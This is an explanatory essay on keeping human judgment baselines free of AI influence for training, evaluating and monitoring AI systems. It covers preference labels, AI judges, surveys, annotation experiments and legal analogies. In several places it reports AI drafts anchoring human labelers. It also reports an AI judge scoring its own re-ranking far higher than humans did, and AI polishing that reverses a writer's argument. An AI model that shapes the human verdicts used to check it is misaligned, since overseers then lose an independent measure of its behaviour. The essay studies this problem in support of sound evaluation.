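# Keeping an uncontaminated human judgment baseline for AI oversight and evaluation

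## What a human judgment baseline is and what it is used for

A human judgment baseline is a set of human judgments kept independent of the AI systems they are used to train, score or monitor. A judgment can be a choice between two chatbot answers, a yes or no on whether a document answers a query, a solution to a test problem or a reply to a survey question about immigration. Developers and researchers use these judgments as evidence of what people want, can do and value. This evidence is useful for checking an AI system only if it comes from a source other than that system.

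AI models can now produce the item being judged and also propose the verdict on it. An AI draft is a label, score, verdict or written assessment that an AI proposes and a person may accept, edit or reject. Approval means accepting the draft, with or without edits. An unaided judgment is a verdict that a person reaches and records before seeing any AI output about the item, apart from the item itself if an AI produced it. An approval and an unaided judgment can look identical in a finished dataset, with the same person's name beside each.

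### Preference labels and reward models

The best-known use of human verdicts is in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) divides the method of that name into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference labels, each recording which of two or more AI outputs a judge preferred, and use them to train a reward model, which predicts which outputs people prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. Judges compare answers because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so it may still be wrong.

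The standard reward model gives each answer a score, r, and turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training finds the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, so any influence on the labels also affects the scores. Suppose 100 unaided judges split evenly between A and B. The best-fitting difference in scores is zero. If an AI draft recommends A, and ten of the fifty people who would have chosen B accept it, the labels become 60 to 40 and the best-fitting difference becomes ln(60/40), about 0.41. The next round of training then pushes the language model towards answers like A, solely because ten judges accepted the AI's recommendation.

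Many developers openly use preference data made by AI, and according to Lambert the exact balance of human and AI data behind the latest models is unknown. Developers who openly choose to use AI labels can test them against human ones. That test is weaker if an AI drafted some of the labels that a dataset lists as human, because the human labels then contain some of the AI's preferences.

### Labels that check AI judges

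An AI judge is an AI model that scores or compares AI outputs in place of a person. Researchers give it instructions, a question and one or more answers, and record its verdict. They use AI judges when a study has more outputs than people can label, and then compare the judge's verdicts with human labels on a sample.

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how AI models respond when users disagree with them, an expert labelled 320 responses using the same codebook as the AI judge. A second expert labelled 100 of those responses without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On one coding question, the judge and the first expert reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The two experts reached 0.54 with each other. The similar figures suggest that the coding distinction is hard for both people and machines,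 but that inference would fail if the second expert had seen either set of labels. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) describes a similar precaution. The researchers labelled 540 instances by hand without seeing the AI judge's initial scores, then used those labels to tune the judge's instructions. If they had seen the scores, they might have tuned the judge towards its own earlier scores.

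A search-engine experiment gives an idea of how far an AI judge can go wrong without anyone noticing. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) compared human relevance labels with those of Umbrela, an AI judge, for 60 systems from a 2024 round of TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations of search technology. With the systems as submitted, the human and Umbrela labels disagreed about which system was better in about 8% of pairs. When the researchers re-ordered every system's results by Umbrela's own grades and scored them again, disagreement rose to 18% of pairs. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 out of a possible 1 on Umbrela's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 on human labels.

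The re-ordering improved the results by human standards, so using an AI judge for it was sound engineering. The error came from using the same judge to measure the improvement. Human labels revealed the error, which they could not have done if the assessors had simply approved Umbrela's grades.

### Capability baselines

A capability baseline is people's measured performance on the tasks that researchers use to test an AI's ability. It gives meaning to claims such as "the model performs at human level". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes giving people the same tasks, instructions, response format and access to external tools as the AI. It suggests testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, developers state how many people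 took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited them, and where the human test differed from the AI's.

If some participants secretly use a chatbot, the baseline includes AI-assisted answers but is presented as the performance of people working alone. Good help raises the human score and makes the tested model look weaker by comparison than it is, while bad help lowers the score and makes the model look stronger. The performance of people with AI is also worth knowing, but a mixture of assisted and unassisted participants doesn't measure how well people do either with AI or without it.

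### Reference collections and value drift

Researchers also use human verdicts as a fixed point for noticing value drift, which is a change over time in the values that a model or a population expresses. They compare later texts, survey answers or verdicts with a dated set of earlier human ones, called a reference collection.

To track how models' values change during training, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at successive points in the process. They estimated how likely the answers were to support, oppose or stay neutral on each topic. Training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral stance on immigration by 0.38, compared with 0.01 for training the same model on the Alpaca dataset. They think the likely reason is that the chatbot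 in WildChat was GPT-3.5, which tends to give neutral, refusal-style answers. Values can also shift between releases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Naser, who traced changes in moral values across released versions of 14 models.

Measurements of this kind show that a model has moved, but not whether it has moved closer to people's views or further from them. Bhatia and colleagues note that earlier researchers compared models with opinion polls and surveys to find out. This comparison works only if the answers are the respondents' own. If respondents let a chatbot write their replies, the survey results shift towards the chatbot's answers, and a real divergence between the model and the public can look like agreement.

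### An illustration: agreement rises from 60 to 80

In an invented example, a model and a group of human judges each label 100 items. Without seeing the model's answers, the judges agree with it on 60 items. They then label the items again with the model's answers displayed. They keep their labels on those 60 items but switch to the model's answer on half of the other 40. Measured agreement rises to 80 out of 100, even though the model has not changed.

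In general, if A is the unaided rate of agreement and s is the share of disagreements in which judges switch to the model's answer, then

measured agreement = A + (1 − A) × s

The judges would produce the same 80 agreements if they agreed with the model on 80 items unaided and never switched, or if they agreed on 50 unaided and switched to its answer on 60% of the rest. The labels alone aren't enough to tell these cases apart, so someone has to collect unaided judgments on at least some of the items.

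Differences between models also shrink. A second model that matches unaided judges on 70 items would reach 85 under the same conditions, so its lead over the first model would fall from ten points to five. These figures don't show whether the judges or the model were right. If the model's answer was correct on all 20 items where the judges switched, the labels became more accurate. They are still poor evidence of the model's accuracy, because the judges might have switched just as readily to a wrong answer.

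Whether human checkers can see a model's label affects how to interpret a published agreement figure. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the stance of each answer. Two of them verified 100 answers together with the assigned stances and reported 92% agreement. The description suggests that they could see GPT-4o's classifications while judging. If so, the reported figure is compatible with unaided agreement of 84%, had they given way on half of the cases they would otherwise have disputed, or 92%, had they given way on none.

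### Three routes of contamination

AI most plainly influences human labels when an annotation tool fills in a suggested label for the person to confirm or correct. The suggestion can anchor the person's judgment, pulling it towards the AI's answer. Dietz and colleagues use the term "rubber-stamp effect" for what follows. Assessors who see an AI's answer first conform to it more often, even when it is demonstrably wrong, and fatigue turns checking into passive agreement. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators' labels also overlapped more with the AI's when they had seen its suggestions. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adds that the errors compound when researchers use such labels to train or calibrate an AI judge. The organisers at least know that the tool shows suggestions, and they can remove them.

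Undisclosed AI use occurs when a judge consults an AI, against the rules or without saying so, in a task meant to collect human judgment. The people running the project do not know this, so their records describe the result as unaided. If the AI is unrelated to the system under test, the labels move towards that AI's answers, and this favours the tested system only where the two models would have answered alike.

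Prior exposure is the influence of a person's earlier use of AI on judgments they later make without it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked volunteers to diagnose a fictitious disease by deciding whether images showed more dark or light cells. Half of the volunteers saw a simulated AI's recommendation above each image. The AI was right on 50 of 60 images and wrong on all ten of one type, where the cells split 40 to 60. The researchers then switched the AI off and showed everyone 25 more images. On the type the AI had got wrong, the assisted volunteers made errors 18% of the time, against 5% for those who had never had help. The new set also included five evenly split images, which had no right answer and on which the AI had never advised. The assisted volunteers classified an average of 2.91 of these five in the direction of the AI's bias,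 against 2.15 for the others.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found the same pattern in a later experiment. With the AI off, the error rate was 24% among people it had assisted and 6% among people it had not. A third group, warned about AI errors before starting, had an error rate of 15%, and the difference from the unassisted group was not statistically significant.

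These experiments used easy visual tasks and a simulated AI, and the unassisted phase came immediately after the assisted one. In the 2026 experiment, the session lasted about 13 minutes. The results don't show how long the influence lasts or how strong it is for judgments about essays or moral questions. They do show that earlier exposure to AI can influence judgments that count as unaided, which is a problem for anyone building a baseline. Every verdict in the final phase counted as unaided because no one had seen an AI output about that image. Removing the AI during the task prevents people from seeing its drafts in the interface or using it without disclosure, but it doesn't remove the effects of prior exposure.

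### Benchmark leakage and ordinary rater error

AI researchers also use the word "contamination" for benchmark leakage, in which test items enter a model's training data and the model scores well because it has already seen the answers. Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting fresh human judgments on new topics and having a trusted body keep some of the test hidden. These measures keep human answers out of the model, but they don't keep AI answers out of the human labels, because an AI can draft labels even for a test that no model has seen before. A leaked test may still have labels from people who worked entirely unaided.

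Independent human judgments still contain ordinary rater error. Dietz accepts that hiding AI scores removes anchoring, but objects that it leaves experts unsupported in a demanding task, where they tire, contradict themselves, miss details and refine their standards as they go. Averaging several people's ratings of the same item cancels some of this error. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) averaged three independent ratings for each of 198 AI answers to reduce noise from individual raters.

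Averaging works to the extent that the judges err separately. If each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ, then the average of n judges has an error variance of

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

When judges' errors are independent, their correlation ρ is zero, and averaging three judges cuts the variance to a third of a single judge's variance, σ². A draft that all the judges see gives them a common source of error, which raises ρ above zero and keeps the variance of their average from falling below ρσ², however many judges are added. Voting can also strengthen the draft's influence. Suppose an item has two possible labels, and every judge would reject the model's label unaided. If each judge who sees that label independently has a 60% chance of adopting it, a majority of five judges will adopt it 68% of the time.

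## When an approved AI draft counts as a person's own judgment

A person who approves an AI draft may have studied the item and agreed, or may have just clicked through to the next one. A human judgment baseline therefore needs a rule for which approvals, if any, count as the person's own judgment. Four criteria seem plausible, though each gets some cases wrong: when the person formed the verdict, whether an opposite draft would have changed it, whether the person could have rejected the draft, and whether they can give their own reasons.

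### Four candidate criteria

Under the timing criterion, a verdict is the person's own if they formed it before they saw the draft. Software can enforce this by hiding the draft until the person submits an answer. But an answer can meet this criterion without reflecting much judgment. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, in which one person rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. No draft had influenced those scores, yet they hardly amount to a judgment. In Vicente and Matute's experiments, volunteers went on repeating a simulated AI's error after the researchers switched the AI off. Their verdicts on the later images also pass the timing test, because they saw no AI suggestion for those images. Conversely, the criterion excludes a teacher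 who reads an AI's proposed mark, works through the exam script line by line and then gives the mark she would have given anyway.

Under the reversal criterion, a verdict is the person's own if they would have given it even if the AI had proposed the opposite. Nobody can observe this for a single approval, because the person saw only one draft, but researchers can estimate it for a group by varying the drafts at random. A judge who always picks the left-hand answer without reading meets the criterion, while a careful pharmacist may not. Suppose an AI draft calls a chatbot's dosage advice unsafe and names a drug interaction that the pharmacist had forgotten. She looks it up, confirms it and marks the advice unsafe. Had the draft called the advice safe, she would have missed the interaction, so her verdict fails the criterion even though she checked it and it is correct.

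The power criterion requires that the person had the evidence, competence, time and authority to reject the draft. An outsider can check much of this by looking at the minutes allowed per item, the judge's access to source material and whether rejecting a draft means extra unpaid work. But an expert with an hour per item can meet the criterion and still approve drafts unread. The criterion can also exclude a person's own judgment. A junior labeller whose supervisor overturns every rejection lacks the power to reject a draft, but may have studied the item and reached the same verdict as the AI, in which case the verdict is still the labeller's own.

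Finally, a project can require people to give reasons for their judgments. Writing a reason requires some engagement with the item, but people are good at producing reasons after the fact. In choice-blindness experiments, researchers secretly swap the option a person chose for one they rejected, and people defend the swapped option as their own choice. Requiring reasons also excludes sound judgments that are hard to put into words. For example, a native speaker can hear that a sentence is wrong without knowing the rule it breaks.

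The pharmacist's case shows why no single criterion will do. She is responsible for her verdict and was right to sign it, so it is hers in the sense that matters to a patient or an employer. But her label can't help measure how often the AI misses drug interactions, because she learned of this one from the AI. Power and reasons bear mainly on responsibility, whereas a baseline needs verdicts that meet the reversal criterion. The easiest way to get them is to collect verdicts before showing drafts, though an early verdict may still be careless or already biased.

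### Who reached the verdict and who wrote the words

A text's wording and its verdict can come from different sources. People often judge whether a text is someone's own by its style, which is evidence only about the wording.

| | A person wrote the words | An AI wrote the words |
|---|---|---|
| **A person reached the verdict** | Unaided judgment in the judge's own words | Human verdict that an AI polished |
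| **An AI reached the verdict** | AI verdict that a person retyped or paraphrased | AI draft that a person approved as it stood |

Suppose two scientists review the same paper. One decides to reject it because the study has no control group, writes this in clumsy English and asks a chatbot to correct the grammar. The other asks a chatbot whether to accept the paper and retypes the answer with a few abbreviations and a spelling mistake. A baseline should keep the first review and discard the second, because only the first contains a human verdict. Software that classifies wording is prone to doing the opposite, because the retyped review looks more human. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) reports that two commercial detectors labelled just over 3% of AI-polished human reviews as AI-generated.

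The distinctions between the table's columns disappear for a preference label. The judge clicks on one of two answers and writes nothing, so the label has no writing style that could hint at where the verdict came from.

Some verdicts fall between two rows of the table. Saha and colleagues simulated a reviewer who skims a paper, notes some key points and gives them to an AI to expand, along with the paper. The points averaged 163 words and the reviews 679. In such a review, a person made the main criticisms, but the AI chose much of the supporting argument and perhaps the emphasis.

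### Whether polishing leaves the verdict alone

A polished verdict remains the person's own only if the AI changes nothing but the language. Abdulhai, White and colleagues tested this in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), using 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after a human expert commented. They gave the original drafts and the expert's comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, then compared the AI revisions with the students' own using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a position in space. The students' revisions moved the essays short distances in many directions, while the AI revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

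One of their examples shows that even a grammar edit can change a writer's argument. A student had concluded that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America was not ready for them. Asked to revise for grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, removed the "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently. The essay's conclusion is still "not ready", but the reason given for it now supports the opposite conclusion.

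The study is weaker evidence about light editing in general than its abstract suggests. The "minimal" prompt told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which few writers would call a light edit. Grammar-only prompts without the expert's comments changed the essays much less. On one embedding scale, the shift was 0.039 for Gemini and 0.051 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrite. Grammar edits changed the essays more when the prompt included the expert's comments, perhaps because the comments also covered claims and evidence, which conflicted with the instruction to fix grammar. Even so, a small average shift doesn't guarantee that any one text keeps its meaning, since the reversed reason about self-driving cars takes up a single sentence.

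Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated little or none of their text with it, and their essays resembled those of the people without access. Among heavy users, the share of essays taking a neutral position was 68.9% higher than in the group without access. These participants chose to rely on the chatbot, so the comparison isn't randomised, and people without a firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write. The heavy users said their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as the people who wrote alone. A writer's satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a text expresses their view.

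Polishing can add content as well as alter it. Saha and colleagues found that models introduced new points into reviews when the prompt included the paper under review, or lacked an instruction to preserve content, or set a word limit above the length of the draft. In one pair of excerpts, the human reviewer says some of the results look good and asks questions about the method, but the polished version opens with a decision to reject and calls the experimental results unconvincing. For their main tests, the researchers withheld the paper, told the model to preserve meaning and discarded any version more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

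*Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), a study of software that predicts whether a conference will accept a paper, gives a stricter test. It counts an edit as presentation-only if the edit keeps the same claims at the same strength and scope, with the same numbers, citations and evidence. An edit fails if it adds or removes a hedge, so the missing "perhaps" alone would have disqualified the Claude Haiku edit.

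The judge can also protect most baselines by recording the score or choice in a locked field and letting the AI edit only the comment. This doesn't help when the comment is itself the data. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), a study of personal narratives, AI rewriting reduced the use of words that mark cause and effect and made the writing more abstract. A collection of AI-polished explanations would therefore contain less explicit reasoning than people originally wrote.

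### Grades of help

The kinds of help can be roughly ranked by how much of the verdict comes from an AI, from none to all of it.

| Grade | What happens | What the AI can contribute to the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unaided judgment | The judge records a verdict before seeing any AI output except the item | Nothing |
| 2. Polishing | An AI corrects the language of a recorded verdict | Nothing, if the edit is presentation-only |
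| 3. Expansion | An AI writes up the judge's key points | Supporting reasons and emphasis |
| 4. Evidence only | An AI finds relevant facts or passages but proposes no verdict | The material that the judge considers |
| 5. Draft second | The judge records a verdict, sees the AI's and may revise | A change of mind, with the first verdict still on file |
| 6. Draft first | The judge sees the AI's verdict, checks it and may edit or reject it | The starting point |
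| 7. One-click approval | The judge accepts the AI's verdict without checking | The whole verdict |

The order of neighbouring grades is debatable. For example, an AI that retrieves only passages that support one side can influence a judge more than a draft that a confident expert reads and rejects. At grade 5 the first verdict is unaided, so a project that stores both verdicts can show the draft afterwards without losing the unaided judgment.

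The effort a judge puts in is a poor guide to the judge's grade. Saha and colleagues modelled a reviewer who collects official advice on good reviewing and pastes it into the prompt but contributes no opinion of the paper under review. This takes more work than a one-line request, but the verdict is still entirely the AI's.

### Extension, evidence and authority

How much AI help is acceptable depends on why a human verdict is needed. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for the people who label AI outputs. They can extend the designers' judgments to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They can supply independent evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, in which case their decision counts because they are a random and representative sample of the public. Coyne doesn't discuss AI help for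 annotators, but the distinction has clear consequences for it.

AI help is most acceptable in extension, where labellers apply the designers' own preferences. Coyne's example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened labellers partly by agreement with their own answers. In extension, designers may overrule any label they dislike. If an AI applies their policy as faithfully as a trained labeller would, little is lost by approving its drafts with one click, provided the designers check a sample themselves. The drafts could still reflect the AI's preferences instead of the designers'.

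How much AI help is acceptable in a judgment used as evidence depends on the question. If the question is factual, such as whether a dosage is correct, help that makes the answer more accurate also makes it better evidence, so a checked draft at grade 6 can be appropriate. If the question is what a community finds offensive, the spread of opinion is part of the answer, and Coyne warns against validating such labels by how well annotators agree. A draft that draws everyone towards one response raises agreement but removes the information the project set out to collect, so the line for these questions falls at grade 2.

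When annotators have the authority to decide a question, even an accurate AI draft can defeat the purpose of asking them. Coyne describes annotators in this role as a "mini-legislature" and argues that designers undermine it when they select people who agree with them, train them on worked examples or override their decisions. Giving annotators a draft from the designers' own model seems to undermine it in a similar way. For example, Coyne gives annotators authority over whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer, because declining raises an issue of democratic legitimacy even though the election has a factual winner. If an AI's recommendation moves the panel to the policy that experts consider best, the panel may not have really made the decision, even if the policy is a good one.

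Legislators vote on bills that their staff drafted, and the laws still count as theirs, but legislators can commission a rival draft, hear opponents, amend the text and take weeks over it. An annotator who sees one recommendation and has a minute to respond can do none of this. The power criterion therefore matters most when people judge with authority. A panel could accept AI help and still decide for itself if it controlled which drafts to request and had time to argue about them.

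Coyne also warns of misattribution, where developers say a process relies on independent judgment but keep much of the control themselves. Responsibility for harm then seems to shift from the developers to the annotators. A developer who reports one-click approvals as "human feedback" creates this impression even if the labels are good.

How much AI help a baseline can accept depends on its use. For labels that check an AI judge, the help must not come from that judge or from anything likely to share its errors, so in practice the limit is grade 2. For a baseline of what people can do alone, the limit is grade 1 if graders mark the quality of writing and grade 2 if they mark only the answer. A reference collection of survey choices can include AI-polished comments beside the choices, but a collection of essays or personal stories can't include polished text because later researchers may want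 to study the wording.

### How law treats borrowed reasoning

Courts have long had to decide whether a judgment is the judge's own when one of the parties wrote it. In *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City*, a 1985 U.S. Supreme Court case, the trial judge announced his decision, set out a framework in a memorandum and then asked the winning side to draft detailed findings. The losing side had a chance to respond. According to the published headnote, the findings remained the court's even where the judge adopted them word for word. The case belongs in the "polished" cell of the table because the judge reached the verdict before a party wrote the findings.

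*Cojocaru*, a Canadian case about a child who suffered brain damage at birth, is harder. The trial judge copied 321 of the judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the plaintiffs' written argument, according to the law blog ABlawg. The defendants appealed, and a majority of British Columbia's Court of Appeal ordered a new trial. York University's *Supreme Court of Canada condones copying in Cojocaru* (2013) recounts that the majority held the wholesale copying was cogent evidence against the usual presumption of judicial integrity and impartiality.

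The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed, holding unanimously that copying a party's submissions, with or without attribution, is not in itself a ground for reversal, according to Slaw's *Judicial Copying in Reasons for Judgment Isn’t Wrong of Itself* (2013). An appeal court should set the judgment aside only if a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had not put their mind to the issues. *What They Said* (2013), a commentary on the ruling, points out that the court didn't regard the copying as "good practice". The trial judge had also rejected some of the plaintiffs' submissions and reached some conclusions in his own words, according to HKU's summary of the case. Selective rejection is useful evidence about annotators too. If a person has never rejected a draft, their record doesn't show that they were checking, though they may have received only good drafts.

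The presumption of integrity given to judges is harder to extend to crowdworkers who approve AI drafts. A judge has taken an oath, has heard both sides and must publish reasons that a higher court can review. A crowdworker paid per item has usually seen only the AI's draft, with nobody arguing against it. It would be reasonable to reverse the burden of proof and treat an approval as the AI's verdict until there is evidence that it reflects the worker's own judgment.

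European data protection law comes closer to that position. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies the system's output without any influence on the result doesn't count. In 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score.

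The guidelines require the reviewer to use this power as well as have it. This protects a loan applicant from a rejection that nobody has read, but the law does not require the reviewer's verdict to be statistically independent of the AI's. A conscientious loan officer who is anchored by the score may satisfy Article 22 and still be a poor source of labels for testing the scoring system. Case law and data protection law can therefore help settle who is responsible for an approved draft, but they offer much less guidance on whether it belongs in a baseline.

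### The objection that people construct preferences when asked

All the criteria so far assume that the person has, or can form, a judgment separate from the draft. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on sixty years of behavioural research to challenge this. People answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and they often form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. If question wording and option order already shape the answer, an AI draft could be just one more influence, and there would be no pure judgment for it to contaminate.

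In PRISM, the researchers found 683 pairs of near-identical exchanges where the same person had rated both. In 136 of these pairs, about 20%, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is, ratings of prompts the researchers considered equivalent differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

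Forty-four of the inconsistent PRISM cases involved the same prompt, answer and model. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, where the person had no preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, where two reasonable ways of judging led to different scores. Someone who rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54 might have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are among all ratings. The labels also depend partly on the content, because the researchers reserved "non-attitude" for material that gives no plausible basis for a preference. It is therefore unsurprising that every inconsistency about generic content fell into that category. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly better and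 a clearly worse answer rest on stable preferences.

A defender of baselines can reply that human labels can contain some error and still serve as a baseline, as long as they are independent of the system being judged. Hesitation, mood and question wording add error, but they don't normally push the labels towards the answers of the model under test, the way an AI draft does.

An invented example shows the difference. Judges choose between two labels for 100 items. On 80 items they have settled views and agree with the model on 64. On the other 20 they have no view and pick at random, agreeing with the model on about 10. Measured agreement is 74%. In general, if q is the share of items without a settled view and A is the agreement on the rest, then

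measured agreement = (1 − q) × A + q / 2

The project can estimate q by asking the judges the same questions again. They repeat their answers on all 80 settled items and on about half of the others, so they agree with themselves 90% of the time. Random answers lower self-agreement by q/2, so q is 20%, and the formula then gives A as 80%.

Now suppose the judges see the model's answer as a draft and follow it only on the 20 items where they have no view. Their agreement with the model rises to 84%, and their self-agreement rises to 100% because they see the same draft both times. The labels look more reliable and the model looks better, although the judges have views on no more items than before. Repeating questions can reveal unstable judgments when judges work without help, but not when they follow the same draft each time.

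The reply rebuts the claim that a draft is just another influence, but it doesn't make every independent label useful. Three unprompted ratings of "Hello" are independent of the model and still reveal nothing about values, so a baseline also needs repeated items and questions people can have views on.

The error is not always as neutral as in the example. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models. Inattention could also explain the inconsistency, though they report that the inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks.

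Letting judges consult a rival company's model may also fail to keep their judgments independent of the model under test. Abdulhai and colleagues tested three models from three different companies, and all three moved the student essays in a common direction. Judges who take advice from one of these models may therefore drift towards the answers of the other two.

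## Measuring how far an AI draft changes the approver's judgment

Researchers can measure how far AI drafts change a group's verdicts by choosing at random who sees a draft. Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, with 410 crowdworkers on a labelling task where several answers can be reasonable.

### Suggested labels for 200 conversation excerpts

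The main excerpts came from 2022 group discussions in which New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and their COVID-19 vaccine decisions. Community workers had drawn up 20 labels for the themes, such as mistrust of the vaccine or the influence of family and friends on health decisions. Annotators ticked every label that fitted an excerpt. In each condition, five people labelled each of 200 excerpts, and nobody worked in more than one condition.

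The control group saw no suggestions. A second group saw GPT-4's labels listed below the excerpt as "Suggested tags", and a third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth group saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted among the options. The researchers then calculated the share of GPT-4's labels that the annotators also chose, under looser and stricter rules for how many of the five had to agree.

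| Annotators who had to choose the label | Control group | Groups that saw GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The ranges cover the three ways of showing suggestions. Highlighting produced the most unanimity, at 38%. Disclosing that the labels came from AI did not notably change how helpful people found them. When the researchers repeated the plain list with labels from Llama 3.1, an openly available model, majorities of annotators chose 65% of its labels.

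The suggestions didn't save time, although the researchers had predicted they would. Annotators in the control group took 54 seconds per excerpt on average, and those who saw GPT-4's labels took between 66 and 79. The assisted groups also had to rate the suggestions, which may explain the extra time. They said they were more confident in their answers and understood the community's concerns better. They failed about as many comprehension checks as the control group, but the checks were easy, and nearly everyone had agreed on them in a pilot.

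### Why F1 and agreement between raters went up

Researchers often score a model against human labels with a measure called F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that people also gave, with recall, the share of people's labels that the model also gave:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a model applies a label to 20 excerpts, and unaided annotators apply it to ten, six of which are among the model's 20. Scored against the annotators' labels, the model has a precision of 6/20, a recall of 6/10 and an F1 of 0.40. The annotators then see the model's labels and accept eight more of them. They have now applied the label to 18 excerpts, 14 of which match the model's. Precision rises to 14/20, recall to 14/18 and F1 to 0.74, although the model's labels have not changed.

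In the experiment, GPT-4's average F1 over the 20 labels was 0.47 against the control group's majority labels and 0.79 against the majority labels of people who had seen its suggestions as a list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people saw Llama's suggestions. The increase varied a lot between labels. For talk of life after the pandemic, GPT-4 scored 0.81 against both groups. For health education by community organisations, its score rose from 0.20 to 0.76, which made it appear reliable on a label where it had barely agreed with unaided people.

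The suggestions also changed how New Yorkers appeared in the data. Majorities of unaided annotators found only four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, compared with 16 about wanting to get back to normal. Among annotators who saw GPT-4's list, the count for data rose to 19, the same as for getting back to normal. A health department could easily draw different conclusions from the two sets of labels about whether publishing more evidence would persuade people.

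Agreement between raters, the usual check for labelling problems, would have been falsely reassuring in this experiment. High agreement normally suggests that a label's meaning is clear enough for different people to apply it consistently. Here, the annotators in each assisted group had all seen the same suggestions, so they could agree with each other simply by agreeing with GPT-4. Unanimous support for GPT-4's labels rose almost fivefold under highlighting, although the excerpts and definitions stayed the same.

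In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025), two annotators checked a model's sentiment and emotion labels on 40 text fragments. They agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. The team then tried a blind condition, without the model's labels, but returned to the first procedure for another 160 fragments. Seeing the labels may have raised agreement considerably, so the 70–80% figure is weak evidence of how well the model identifies emotion.

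This doesn't prove that GPT-4's suggestions were wrong. Unaided annotators in the pilot had only low to medium agreement, so their majority vote is an unreliable standard, and the suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had missed. The control labels are still the better test of GPT-4, because it had no part in making them. Labels from another model would also have inflated GPT-4's score. Llama and GPT-4 scored an average F1 of 0.62 against each other, higher than either scored against unaided people.

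### Evidence on experts and newer models

The experiment used old models: a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and Llama 3.1 from 2024. A current model might suggest labels that are harder to fault, which would make people more willing to accept them. It might also match unaided judgments more often, which would leave fewer verdicts to change. The experiment can't show which effect is larger. It also used crowdworkers with no special knowledge of the communities, and the researchers say domain experts might be more willing to reject a suggestion.

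More recent projects give only partial answers because they didn't compare randomly assigned groups. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on inferring personal attributes from text in several languages, annotators made their own judgment before they saw a model's. An expert later ruled on a set of disputed cases. By those rulings, the original annotators were rarely wrong when they applied a label (precision was above 0.9 for eight of the nine labels), but they often missed about half of the cases they should have labeled. The model found some of the missed cases, including an Italian remark that something "doesn't look vegetarian", which hints at the speaker's diet.

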